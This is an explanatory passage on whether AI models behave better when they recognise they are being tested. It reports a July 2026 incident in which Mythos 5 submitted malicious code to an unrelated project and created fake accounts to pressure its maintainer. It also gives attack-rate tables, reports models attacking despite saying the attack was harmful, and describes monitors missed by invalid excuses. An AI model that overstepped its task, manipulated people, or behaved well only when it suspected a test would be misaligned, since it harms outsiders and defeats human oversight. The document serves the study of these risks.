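The same question arose after a serious incident in July 2026. AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

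Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
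| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attempted one.

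Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, and they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test.

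By a rough calculation, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognize 99.5% of the scenarios as tests for recognition alone to explain its 0.3% attack rate. This assumes that it never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. The same assumptions give 98.3% for Opus 5. Anthropic's internal readings linked suspicion of a test to a choice in only about a third of these models' transcripts. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and telling it about the test hardly changed how often it cheated.

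This suggests that some of the improvement is real, not just a result of models recognizing the test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the internal readings came from other tests, and a staged hacking exercise may be much easier to recognize. Cheating on a task is also a different kind of misbehavior from attacking a stranger. For Opus 5.5, Järviniemi and colleagues found signs that recognition contributed, since the model more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that reason this way generally don't attack.

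Recognizing a simulation can have the opposite effect. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated, yet it attacked in 32%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. It may be more dangerous than they are, or it may have treated the attacks as harmless because it thought nothing was real. (They were outside the scope of its task either way.)

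A model that behaves worse in simulations is dangerous if it mistakes real use for a simulation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was attacking as "personas". In earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, the developers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5's July attack. They rewound the record to just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited its summary of earlier work, and let it continue with simulated tools. When they added about four pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 pieces of evidence, it attacked every time it resumed the task. When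 they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. A test made up of questions about right and wrong would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. The models' training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, which could explain the gap without any deception.

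### Why more tests don't settle it

Evaluators can vary most cues, but not the fact that the model is being tested, so adding more tests can't rule out a rule that depends on recognizing a test. Real models don't recognize every test, though, so testing still provides some evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 random tests but recognizes 95% of them. Only the other 150 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Passing all 150 shows, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate in such situations is below about 2%. If it had recognized none of the 3,000, the limit would be about 0.1%. If it recognizes 99.9% of them, only three are left, and passing those shows that the rate is below about 63%.

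Even these figures are optimistic. They depend on the tests a model fails to recognize being typical of real use, but those tests may be the ones with the least obvious opportunities to do harm. The evaluator also has to know how many tests the model recognized, and different ways of measuring this can give results as far apart as 2% and 45%.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model

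One remedy is to build tests from records of real use, so that they contain fewer signs that they are staged. The replay of the July attack came close to this because it started from a real transcript. Even so, GPT-6 Astra recognized the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their results. Real records help only if the simulated events that follow are also realistic, and a simulator has to invent the replies of websites, programs and people.

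Developers can also compare test results with a model's behavior in deployment. This is the only direct check on whether the two differ, but it comes after release and depends on someone noticing the failures. Companies often use another AI model to review an agent's actions and reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that such a monitor would probably not have flagged Anthropic's earlier incident, because the model's reasoning contained invalid excuses for what it was doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

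Evidence from inside the model could help most, because researchers can try to change what the model represents about its situation without changing the task. They could find the pattern of activity that appears when the model represents its situation as a likely test, weaken that pattern, and rerun the evaluation. If misbehavior rose sharply, the original score would have depended on the model detecting the test. They would also need to weaken unrelated patterns by the same amount for comparison, since any disturbance might make a model behave worse. No change in behavior would be reassuring only if they had found everything the model uses to detect a test.

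Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats misalignment that shows up everywhere separately from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that a severe, undetected problem of the first kind is very unlikely. For the second kind, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges as a limitation that models may have more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by the recent incidents.

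METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the risk report in a review published in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on material withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the best reason to expect little harm from these models was their limited capabilities, and that reason weakens as models become more capable, however well they do in tests.
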